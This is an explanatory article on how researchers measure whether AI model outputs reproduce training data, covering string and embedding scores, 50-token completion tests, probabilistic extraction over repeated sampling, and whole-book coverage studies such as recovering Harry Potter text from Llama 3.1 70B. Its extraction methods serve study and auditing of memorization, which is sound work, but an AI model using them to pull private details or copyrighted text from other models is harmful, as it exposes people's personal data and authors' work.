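# How to measure whether an AI model's output reproduces existing work: exact match, edit distance, embeddings and expert judgment

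## What has to be decided before an output can be called a reproduction

Generative AI models produce text, images, music and computer code after training on large collections of existing work. Most of their output matches no single item in those collections, but some does. A language model given the opening line of a famous novel can produce the page that follows, and a music generator can produce a tune that a listener recognises. Whether an output is new or a reproduction matters to people whose private details are in the training data, to authors and composers, to courts, and to developers who tell customers that their products rarely copy.

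Researchers test whether an output reproduces an existing work by looking for identical strings, counting the small edits that separate the two, comparing their embeddings (numerical representations), or asking experts. The same output can count as a copy by one method and as original by another, so published rates vary widely. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) mention estimates that language models memorize anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of their training sequences, and stress that each figure applies only to the procedure, model and dataset used to obtain it.

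### Weights, prompts and outputs

A language model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to predict text well. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding rule then selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling selects tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the output can vary from run to run.

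Memorization is a property of a model's weights, which hold enough about a particular training item for someone to recover it. In Lemley and Cooper's example, Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, is given the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". It then assigns a very high probability to each next token of the first Harry Potter novel, so greedy decoding writes out the book's text. Regurgitation occurs when an output repeats training material word for word or nearly so. Extraction is deliberately prompting a model to output memorized material. Writers disagree on whether regurgitation includes extraction. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, count a copy as regurgitation whatever the user wanted, which makes extraction its deliberate form, whereas Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for copying that nobody intended. The broader usage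 is easier to apply because nobody can tell from an output what the user intended.

A long enough passage of training text in an output shows that the model's weights held it, since chance will not put hundreds of words in the right order. The absence of such a passage is much weaker evidence that the weights don't hold the text. Lemley and Cooper gave the same Llama model the first sentences of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, a novel in its training data, and got back a different story, though it named the hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned. Another prompt, or a thousand repetitions of the same one, might still produce the book's text.

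Text that a system fetches from the web is a separate case. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish the model from the system around it, which includes the interface, content filters and other software. When the system searches the web, it adds the text of the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model can then copy an article that was never in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues show that such copying reveals little about the model's weights. They pasted 50-token openings of Wikipedia articles into a prompt and told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with public training data, to repeat them exactly. It did so for 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from articles written after its training. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable.

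The experiment used pasted text, not search results, but a fetched page occupies the same place in the prompt, so the result should apply to search too. A publisher may not care whether its article came from a fetched page or from the model's weights, but a tester has to distinguish the two because the remedies differ. A developer can filter or license fetched pages without changing the weights, while text in the weights calls for retraining or for a filter on everything the model produces. Anyone measuring memorization in a product with search must therefore turn search off, or record what it fetched and discount the overlap.

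### The choices inside every measurement

Every reported rate of copying depends on several decisions, and a reader who does not know them cannot interpret the number. One decision is the choice of reference, the existing work with which the output is compared. It may be one news article, all the novels of one author, or a whole training set. Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so researchers often compare against a stand-in. The reference also determines what kind of resemblance can count. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two pictures. Stable Diffusion, an image model, answered the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" with a grainy but unmistakable copy of a photograph from its training data. DALL·E 3 drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, which does not closely resemble any existing picture, although the character is easily recognizable. If the reference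 is a single training image, only the first picture is a reproduction, but the owner of the Darth Vader character would compare the second with the character itself.

The unit of comparison can be a character, a token or a word; in music it can be a note or a frame, a slice of audio lasting a fraction of a second. It also has to be decided how to clean up the text before comparing it, such as whether "The" matches "the" and whether a missing comma breaks a match. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes how these choices were made in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that fine-tuned commercial models (trained them further on a small set of texts) and reported how much of various copyrighted books they reproduced. The study's software ignores capitals, strips punctuation from the book and splits words at punctuation,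 so "don't" becomes two units and five matching "words" may be fewer than five actual words. But a comparison with no clean-up can understate copying. Lemley and Cooper report that when Llama 3.1 70B regenerated the first Harry Potter novel, the text matched the original at 99.2%, and most of the remaining differences were formatting and American spelling. A strict comparison would end a match at every "mum" that became "mom".

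The next decision is how long a match must be, since any two English texts share runs of two or three words. The study that Cooper criticises accepted runs of five words, such as Cooper's invented example "two cups on the table", whereas most researchers require at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, before calling a match extraction. Cooper favours longer matches because each added word multiplies the possible sentences, so the odds of a chance match drop steeply with length. Cooper has published rival measures of book copying and so is not neutral, but these objections concern definitions and code that anyone can inspect.

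A comparison then yields a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. In one of their tests, Cooper and colleagues let a 50-token output differ from the reference by up to five token edits. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known alternative from Ippolito and colleagues, who counted any output with a BLEU score (defined below) above 0.75 as a reproduction. They chose 0.75 by reading samples, and the test found twice as much memorization as an exact comparison. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, instead present this test as a length-normalised edit distance, a different formula that would sort some outputs differently.

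The prompt matters as much as the score. The most common prompt is the passage that precedes the target in the training text. Xiong and colleagues cite findings that longer prompts of this kind extract more training text, and that random sampling nearly doubles the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding. A prompt can also reveal the target text. In a hypothetical example from Cooper, a plot summary in the prompt mentions Frodo, a companion called Sam, and a decision "to go down to the marsh". The model then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight consecutive words of the imaginary book. The summary shares no five-word run with those eight words, so a filter that removes only such runs would still count the match as evidence of memorization.

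The last thing to decide is the denominator, where most misreadings start. In the survey by Satvaty and colleagues, one team found that memorized text made up 0.1% to 1% of what several open models generated, and another found that GPT-Neo models could complete about 1% of their training data when given the preceding words. The first figure is a share of the output, while the second is a share of the training data. An earlier test on GPT-2 confirmed the memorization of only 0.00001% of the training data, because people had to check the candidates by hand. Pooling outputs also affects the count. In the book study, as Cooper reconstructs it, a novel of 300 excerpts would give 30,000 outputs, and a word of the book counted as reproduced if a matching run in any one of them covered it. A five-word phrase that appeared once in those outputs but six times in the book would count six times.

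### The scores

Take a reference x of r units and an output y of c units. Exact match is 1 if the two have the same length and agree at every position, and 0 otherwise. Position-by-position match softens this by counting the agreeing positions:

position match = (number of positions i where xᵢ = yᵢ) / r

One extra word at the start shifts everything after it and ruins the result. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, avoids that problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into y. A computer fills in a grid in which d(i, j) is the distance between the first i units of x and the first j units of y. The edges are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and every other cell follows from its neighbours:

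d(i, j) = the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, and d(i−1, j−1) + s

Here s is 0 if xᵢ = yⱼ and 1 if not. The last cell, d(r, c), is the distance. Five edits mean a lot in ten words and little in a thousand, so researchers normalise:

edit similarity = 1 − d(r, c) / max(r, c)

The longest shared run is the largest k for which some k consecutive units of x also stand consecutively in y. N-gram overlap works with all runs of a fixed length n:

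n-gram overlap = (n-grams of x that also occur in y) / (r − n + 1)

Jaccard similarity drops order between the pieces. If A and B are the sets of words (or of n-grams) in the two texts, it is the size of what they share divided by the size of what they contain together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

BLEU comes from machine translation, where Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed it in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human graders. For n from 1 to 4 it takes pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A reference word can pay for only as many matches as it has occurrences. Without that rule the output "the the the the the the the" would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2 out of 7. A penalty P lowers the result for short outputs:

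BLEU = P × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where P = 1 if c > r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

ROUGE-L was built for grading summaries. Lin, in *ROUGE*, starts from the longest common subsequence, L: the largest number of units that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then combines the share of the reference and the share of the output that L covers:

R = L / r, Q = L / c, ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × Q / (R + β² × Q)

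The two shares count equally when β = 1, and only R counts when β is very large. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although each shares exactly one two-word sequence with the reference.

Embedding similarity abandons the words themselves. A trained network turns each text, image or recording into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that items with similar content tend to get similar vectors. For vectors u and v the usual score is the cosine of the angle between them:

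cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity between embeddings runs from −1 to 1. Its value depends on the network that produced the vectors, so a threshold chosen for one network is not valid for another. Memorization researchers mostly use simple string measures because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, it is hard to design a measure of similarity in meaning that distinguishes a copied passage from a model's general knowledge of the subject.

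### Twelve words, three versions

The words "Some years ago never mind how long precisely having little or no" appear near the opening of Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (punctuation removed). Suppose three models produce the following.

- Version A: "Well some years ago never mind how long precisely having little or"
- Version B: "Some years ago don't mind how long exactly having little or nothing"
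- Version C: "A while back the exact date hardly matters being all but without"

With words as units and no attention to capitals, the scores are these.

| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | no | no |
| Position match | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Edit distance (similarity) | 2 (83%) | 3 (75%) | 12 (0%) |
| Longest shared run | 11 words | 3 words | 0 |
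| Three-word overlap | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Jaccard, single words | 11/13 = 0.85 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0 |
| BLEU | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, β = 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0 |

Version A shifts Melville's text by one word, inserting "Well" at the start and deleting "no" from the end. Its edit distance is 2, and eleven words remain in one unbroken run, but the position match is zero because none of them is in its original place. Version B replaces the fourth, eighth and twelfth words. Nine words keep their original places, but the longest run is only three words.

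BLEU gives the oddest result. For Version A the four shares are 11/12, 10/11, 9/10 and 8/9, whose product is 2/3 and whose fourth root is 0.90. Version B contains no four-word sequence from the reference, so p₄ is zero and so is the whole score, though three quarters of the words are Melville's. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for averages over a large body of text, where a zero should hardly ever occur, so researchers who apply it to short passages are using it outside its design. They also warned that scores for single sentences often depart from human judgment.

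Whether a version counts as a near-verbatim match depends on the measure and the threshold. At a threshold of 80% edit similarity, Version A counts and Version B does not; at 70%, both do. Only A counts if the rule requires a shared run of at least five words, and only B counts if more than half the words must match in the same position. The scores also depend on how the text is cleaned up before comparison. If capitalization counts, "some" in Version A no longer matches "Some", so A's edit distance rises to 3 and its longest run drops to 10 words. If the software splits "don't" in two, Version B's edit distance rises from 3 to 4.

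Version C shares no word with the original and scores zero on every string measure, but it says what Melville said in the same order. Only an embedding or a reader could connect the two. Whether a particular embedding would do so depends on the network and the threshold, and nobody can work that out by hand.

A musicologist or literary scholar can judge what the formulas leave out: whether the shared part is distinctive or a stock phrase, whether both works borrowed it from a third, and whether it gives the work its character. Courts rely on such expert testimony when they ask whether two works are substantially similar. But experts are slow, and their answers depend on what they are asked to attend to. In the BLEU study, ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rated the same translations. The English group rated one of the two human translators clearly above the other.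 The Chinese group, who could read the originals, found the two indistinguishable, probably because they cared more about accuracy than about fluent English.

### False alarms and misses

A test for reproduction can raise a false alarm, when a score clears the threshold although the model had memorized none of the reference, or miss a real reproduction, when the score falls below it. Tightening the test usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. Cooper and colleagues measured this effect by giving OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data and asking for an exact continuation. Over ten tokens it succeeded in 7.54% of cases, but the same procedure had a false-alarm rate of 1.84% on passages from after its training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been text that was simply predictable. Over 50 tokens the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%,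 and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out not to be new to the model. The longer test removed practically all the false alarms, but also nine tenths of the hits, some of which were surely genuine.

Researchers in this field generally accept that their tests will miss some reproductions. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote Nicholas Carlini, who led many of the early extraction studies, as preferring "a lower bound that's irrefutable" to a best estimate, because the aim was to prove that models leak private data. This approach works for showing that a model leaks, but it is unsuitable for a developer who claims that a model does not, because a test designed to avoid false alarms will miss much of what the developer should worry about.

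Privacy cases also show why no single minimum length can serve every purpose. Satvaty and colleagues imagine training data that give John Smith's phone number as 012345678, and a model that writes a new sentence about calling John Smith and entering that number. Because the sentences differ, edit distance and BLEU on the whole sentence show little similarity, and a 50-token minimum excludes the match. A random guess would match a nine-digit number only once in a billion tries, so nine matching digits can be stronger evidence of reproduction than nine matching words of common English. If the test misses this match, a model that reveals a real person's phone number will be reported as safe.

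Both errors can affect copyright lawsuits. Cooper spoke publicly about the book study after people involved in current or possible lawsuits asked to rely on it. A false alarm could send a case forward on phrases that any competent writer would produce. A miss can cause an author to lose a good claim, because the law does not require an identical copy. Cooper points out that even a correct finding of extraction does not by itself show whether there is market substitution, that is, whether people could use the output instead of buying the book. For example, scattered five-word fragments could not replace a novel, however many of its words they cover.

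If the question is whether an output is original, the search has to extend beyond the training data, because a poem that repeats an older poem is unoriginal whether the model memorized the lines or arrived at them by chance. A false alarm means that someone who used a stock phrase is accused of plagiarism, while a miss means that Version C passes as new writing.

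## Short completion tests on known training text

The most common test for memorization uses text that the tester knows was in the training data. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens and gives the model the first 50 as a prompt. The model generates 50 more tokens by greedy decoding, and a program compares them with the passage's last 50. The passage counts as extracted only if all 50 match. The tester repeats this for thousands of passages and reports the share extracted.

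Satvaty and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found that researchers mostly use 50 tokens for each half, and developers often publish such a rate when they release a model. These lengths are only a convention. The developers of Pythia, a family of open models used in several of the studies below, tested with 32 tokens for each half. The amount of text in 50 tokens also varies. The usual average is 37 words, but it is only 25 in the Pile, a public training collection that mixes computer code with books and web pages.

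### From hand-checked outputs to a scored test

The design grew out of two earlier studies. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues prompted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with short strings from the internet and checked suspicious outputs by hand, using web searches. They identified about 600 memorized examples from 40 gigabytes of training data. The 0.00001% in the survey by Satvaty and colleagues comes from this study, but some of the original team calculated the same result as 0.00000015% in a follow-up, more than sixty times lower.

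In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) then studied repeated text in training data. They built tools to find it and trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of a web text collection called C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated strings of 50 tokens. The models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized text about ten times less often.

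*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) took prompts from the training data and compared the model's completions with the same data, so nobody had to check outputs by hand. It defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model, given p, produces s by greedy decoding. For example, if the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

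Testing every passage of the Pile on the largest model in the study would have taken a single graphics processor more than 30 years, so the researchers drew samples of about 50,000 passages. One kind of sample was uniformly random. Another over-represented repeated text, with 1,000 passages for each band of repetition (such as 6 to 8 copies, or 724 to 861 copies) at each of several lengths up to 500 tokens. The last 50 tokens of each passage were the answer, and everything before them was the prompt.

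### Size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. On the sample rich in repeated text, they found that a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the extraction rate. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Prediction skill therefore explains only a small part of the GPT-Neo rate.

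The rate also rose steadily with repetition, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times. In the same test on the three C4 models, deduplication again reduced memorization, but by less than the earlier tenfold figure. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, the model trained without repeated strings reproduced 1.2%, against 3.6% for the model trained on everything. Deduplication no longer helped beyond roughly 100 copies, probably because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some near-copies.

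The completion rate depends on the length of the prompt as well as on the model. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A developer who tested only with 50 tokens would have missed about half of the passages the model could complete with 450.

These percentages don't measure how much of the Pile the model had memorized, because the sample was full of repeated text. On the uniformly random sample, with prompts of 950 tokens, the same model completed 7% of the passages. The smallest GPT-Neo completed 4%, and the largest GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 2%. From the random sample, Carlini and colleagues concluded that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, beyond what GPT-2 could complete. Depending on the sample and prompt, someone could therefore accurately cite 65%,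 33%, 7% or 1% for the same model.

### The same outputs under different scores

The scoring rule alone can double the measured rate of copying. In the standard test, the model's continuation must match the text that followed the prompt in the sampled passage. Carlini and colleagues also tried counting a success if the prompt and the model's continuation appeared together anywhere in the training data. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of outputs passed the standard test and 32.6% passed the looser one. A prompt that occurs many times can have several different continuations, and a model that copies one of the others fails the standard test. The team kept the stricter rule for its other experiments because searching all the training data takes a lot of computation.

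Exact matching also misses near copies. It classed some passages with thousands of copies in the Pile as not memorized by the largest GPT-Neo, even though many of the model's completions were mostly correct and differed only in characters that did not affect the meaning. A BLEU threshold like the one Ippolito and colleagues proposed would catch many of these.

*Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of memorization in 95 languages, gives the most direct comparison of scores. The study took up to 50,000 passages per language from mC4, a multilingual web collection, prompted each model with 35, 85 or 135 tokens, and asked for 15 more. It scored GPT-style models by exact match, BLEU, ROUGE-L and log-likelihood. Log-likelihood needs no generated text. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true continuation, so values closer to zero mean that the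 model gives the training text a higher probability. The results for the shortest and longest prompts were as follows.

| Model | Languages | Prompt (tokens) | Exact match | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 560 million parameters | 95 | 35 | 0.22% | 3.2 | 9.8 | −44.4 |
| | | 135 | 0.56% | 3.9 | 10.1 | −40.9 |
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 48 | 35 | 0.31% | 4.1 | 5.7 | −33.7 |
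| | | 135 | 0.32% | 3.5 | 4.8 | −31.1 |
| mGPT, 13 billion | 48 | 35 | 1.01% | 7.1 | 7.6 | −32.2 |
| | | 135 | 1.56% | 8.6 | 8.4 | −29.5 |

The ranking of the three models depends on the score. With the longer prompt, the 13-billion model ranks first on exact match and BLEU, the 560-million model second and the 1.3-billion model last. The 560-million model ranks last by a wide margin on log-likelihood but first on ROUGE-L. One likely reason is that the scores depend on different passages. Exact match counts only the small minority of passages that a model recalls completely. Average log-likelihood depends on all passages, most of which no model has memorized, so it partly measures how well a model predicts text in general. ROUGE-L allows gaps, so a model can score on it without recalling any passage.

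The 560-million model is a poor comparison because its figures cover 95 languages while those of the two larger models cover 48, and the larger models learned from a more balanced version of the data. The two larger models are more comparable with each other, and all four scores rank the 13-billion model above the smaller one, but by different margins. With the longer prompt, its exact-match rate is almost five times as high, its BLEU score about two and a half times as high and its ROUGE-L score one and three quarters times as high. For similarly built models, the choice of score here changed the level of the results and the size of the gap but not the ranking. Only exact match and log-likelihood apply to the mT5 family, and with the longer prompt those two scores also agree on the ranking.

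Two other findings in the study do depend on the score. When the 1.3-billion model was given longer prompts, log-likelihood improved, exact match hardly moved, and BLEU and ROUGE-L fell. For the same model, languages with more training text tended to have higher memorization rates by exact match and ROUGE-L (plain correlations of 0.22 and 0.42) but lower rates by BLEU and log-likelihood (−0.18 and −0.39).

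Luo and colleagues conclude that, among similar languages, those with less data are memorized more. They base this on their own correlation measure, which compares only languages the model represents in similar ways. The correlation is negative under all four scores for the 1.3-billion model. The result is less stable for the 13-billion model, where the correlations for exact match and ROUGE-L turn positive when the similarity cut-off is strict. Anyone using this result to decide which languages need extra privacy checks would want to look at more than one score.

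### Counting attempts

The completion test uses greedy decoding, but most chatbots sample, and a user can ask again. Carlini and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations and returns the most probable one overall. It raised measured memorization by less than 2 percentage points on average. They left out random sampling because they were looking for memorized text, and sampling tends to produce more novel text.

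*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that greedy decoding can miss training text that a model can reproduce with sampling. In one example, Pythia 12B with greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token target. It ranked the correct next token second, so it produced a different word and never returned to the passage. If it had produced the correct token, every later token of the target would have been its top prediction. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% probability of producing the whole target.

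Their measure starts from that probability. Let q be the chance that the model produces the full target in one attempt. To find it, the tester feeds the model the entire passage once, reads off the probability of each correct token given the ones before it, and multiplies them. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

and reaching a chance of at least p requires

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

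In the example with q = 0.162, four attempts give an even chance of extracting the passage and fourteen give a 90% chance. The tester does not have to generate any of these outputs, so the calculation takes no more computation than the ordinary test.

Hayes and colleagues applied this to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, using 50-token prompts and targets and sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. With Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted the targets for 1.3% of the emails, and sampling with enough attempts could extract them for up to 9.04%. With Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. The rate has a ceiling because a target with even one token outside the top 40 has zero probability, so no number of attempts will produce it.

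The greedy rate can also exaggerate what ordinary users see. Suppose every token in a 50-token target is the model's first choice, with 90% probability. Greedy decoding extracts the target every time, but sampling produces it only about once in 194 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ is roughly 0.005. For Pythia 2.8B, if a passage counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, users need more than 17 attempts for the extraction rate to reach the greedy rate. If the chance must be at least 99.9%, they need more than 169.

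The ranking of models changed here too. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo was more likely to leak at every number of attempts. A buyer comparing the two on the usual test would wrongly choose GPT-Neo as the safer model. The two models are close in size and learned from the same collection, so this is stronger evidence against relying on one score than the multilingual table is.

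Hayes and colleagues do not recommend particular values of n and p because the stakes differ. Someone trying to extract a phone number can often check a guess by other means, so one success in thousands of attempts may be enough, while the same risk for a stock phrase would not matter. To check that many attempts do not produce matches by luck, they ran the calculation on emails from another collection. With the most permissive setting they tried, a 10% chance, practically none of those emails was extractable until there were more than 50,000 attempts.

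### Counting tokens

Another way to replace yes or no is to ask how much of a passage comes back. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, counted how far a model gets before its first mistake. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 9,723 medical questions and answers, prompted it with the first 100 characters of each, and counted the consecutive words that matched the original from that point on. If the model recalls each further word with the same probability r, the chance of recalling exactly n words is

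rⁿ × (1 − r)

The measured lengths came close to a geometric distribution, with most passages at or near zero and a few long runs.

With a distribution like this, an average hides the cases that matter most for privacy. After ten passes through the medical data, the longest recalled run was already more than ten words, although the training loss, the usual measure of how closely a model fits its data, was still high. A small sample can also miss these cases. If a tester checks 1,000 of the 9,723 passages at random, the chance of missing all ten of the most heavily memorized ones is about one in three.

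Counting only up to the first mistake penalizes small slips heavily. Version A of the *Moby-Dick* sentence, which reproduced eleven words in a row after an added "Well", would score zero on this measure, while Version B, with only nine of the words, would score three. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, instead count mistakes over the whole target. At each position of a 10-token target, they give the model the true text up to that point and check whether its first choice is the true next token. The number of wrong first choices is k, so k = 0 is an exact match and k = 10 is a complete failure. Because the model always continues from the true text, a mistake at one position does not carry over to later ones.

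One example uses the training sentence "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". When prompted with everything through "456", a model answers "666". The standard test records a failure, so the number looks safe. But once the first digit of the answer is corrected to "7", the model supplies the remaining "89" by itself.

Pythia 6.9B completed 10.5% of 7,000 passages from seven parts of the Pile without error (k = 0), and almost another 19% with one or two wrong tokens (k = 1 or 2). It completed over 40% of the GitHub passages without error, but got between four and six tokens wrong on most passages from Hacker News, a discussion site. A good language model often guesses half of the next ten tokens correctly in text it has never seen, so k = 5 is no sign of memorization, and Chen and Shokri go too far in describing all of the remaining 89.5% as partially memorized. The passages with one or two errors are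 more worrying, and the researchers recovered some of them with a modified decoding method. Ten tokens is also short enough that a noticeable share of exact matches can be text the model could have predicted anyway, as the Wikipedia test on OLMo 2 showed.

Partial scores can also serve as an early warning of memorization during fine-tuning. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Mistral models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch they ran a completion test with prompts of 12, 16 or 20 tokens and a target of 20. They also measured the share of 4-, 5- and 6-token sequences that the output had in common with the target, in any order. Examples that a model reproduced exactly after a given epoch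 had usually scored well above the others on this measure one epoch earlier.

They then stopped fine-tuning once the average score over the training examples passed 20%. This more than halved exact memorization in each model they tabulated, but it also reduced performance on the task.

| Model | Memorized, full fine-tuning | Memorized, early stop | Task performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.4 |
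| Pythia 6.9B | 16.0% | 7.2% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 7.6% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.0% | 8.1% | 8.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.8% | 9.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.7% | 11.6% | 7.9 |

Slack and Al Moubayed call the loss minimal, but a drop of seven to nine points from the best result would matter to most people who fine-tune a model. They got a better trade-off by adding a penalty for overconfidence in particular n-grams to the training objective, which left 5.5% of examples memorized on average, with a loss of about five points. These percentages are much higher than the 1% of the Pile, but they describe a few thousand examples that the model had just seen several times, and the target was less than half as long.

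### What a completion test cannot settle

All these measures need the training data. Carlini and colleagues tested OPT, a family of models from Meta whose training data overlap with the Pile but are not identical to it. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo, which is about five hundred times smaller. OPT's developers had deduplicated their data, which might explain the gap, but the test might equally have used passages that OPT never saw in that form. The researchers could not tell which without the original training data. Outside testers of commercial models usually lack that data too.

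The design also assumes a model that writes from left to right. T5, an older family of Google models, learned to fill in words deleted at random from a text, so Carlini and colleagues changed the task and counted a passage as memorized if the model restored all of the missing 15%. Among passages with 100 copies, the 3-billion-parameter T5 succeeded on 3.5%, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo of similar size. The tasks and the training collections both differed, so these two numbers don't show which model memorized more of its training text.

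Even with the right data and the right kind of model, the test tries only one prompt and accepts only one continuation. The text that precedes a passage in the training data is likely the most helpful prompt a tester would think of, but it does not always make the model produce the passage. Satvaty and colleagues describe a comparison by Nasr and colleagues, who prompted the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched for its outputs in the training data. This search found some text that had failed the completion test and missed some that had passed it. A completion rate is therefore a lower bound on how much training text the model has memorized.

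Carlini and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce extraction by limiting how much text a user may enter. Such a limit would also stop outside auditors from prompting with long passages of training text, which nearly doubled the amount extracted in the same study.

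## Whole books: counting long near-verbatim passages

A completion test checks 50 tokens at a time, but an author who sues over a novel needs to know how much of that novel a model can reproduce. An average over many books does not show this. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of those passages, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

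The study covered 14 models and 200 books, and it tested every part of each book. A window of 100 tokens supplies a 50-token prompt and a 50-token target, and the tester calculates the probability that the model continues the prompt with exactly that target, as Hayes and colleagues do. The window then moves ten characters forward, which gives about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*. A target counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. The score for the book is

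coverage = characters inside at least one extracted target / characters in the book

Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.3% on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. When the researchers required a probability of at least 50%, the score fell to 43.3%. On *Sandman Slim*, the Richard Kadrey novel that Llama failed to continue in the earlier example, no model reached 0.4% at any threshold. Most of the 200 books scored below 2% even with Llama 3.1 70B. Models of similar size also differed on the same book. On Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, Llama scored 49.1%, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B 5.8% and DeepSeek V1 67B 3.9%. Because scores vary this much between books and models, a claim about one book and one model needs its own test.

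Coverage is a conservative measure. The researchers ran the same procedure on Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which came out after Llama's training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no target had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³%, so a threshold far below 0.1% would probably also have avoided false positives. Here too, longer prompts revealed more, with coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rising from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompts grew from 50 to 800 tokens.

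Coverage also counts only exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, gives an example in which a model had a 14.3% chance of producing a passage exactly and 14.8% and 6.7% chances of producing two close variants. The chance of a near-verbatim match was therefore at least 35.8%, two and a half times the chance of an exact match.

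### One output against one book

Even full coverage does not mean that someone without the book could get it out of the model. Each target needs the 50 tokens before it as a prompt, so the tester must already have at least half the text. Llama produced its near-copy of the first Harry Potter novel without such prompts. After the first few words, it continued only from its own output, except that Cooper and colleagues added a chapter heading wherever it stopped.

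The usual scores are hard to apply to texts as long as a novel. Strict equality fails if one word in 80,000 differs. Edit distance tolerates small changes, but it also counts the text in the output that wasn't copied. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract *The Hobbit* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model wrote 167,153 words, while the book has 95,343. Even if that output had contained the entire book, the other 71,810 words would have kept edit similarity at or below 57%. Chance matches raise the score instead, because the best alignment of two unrelated novels pairs up many instances of "the" and "and", which puts their similarity above zero.

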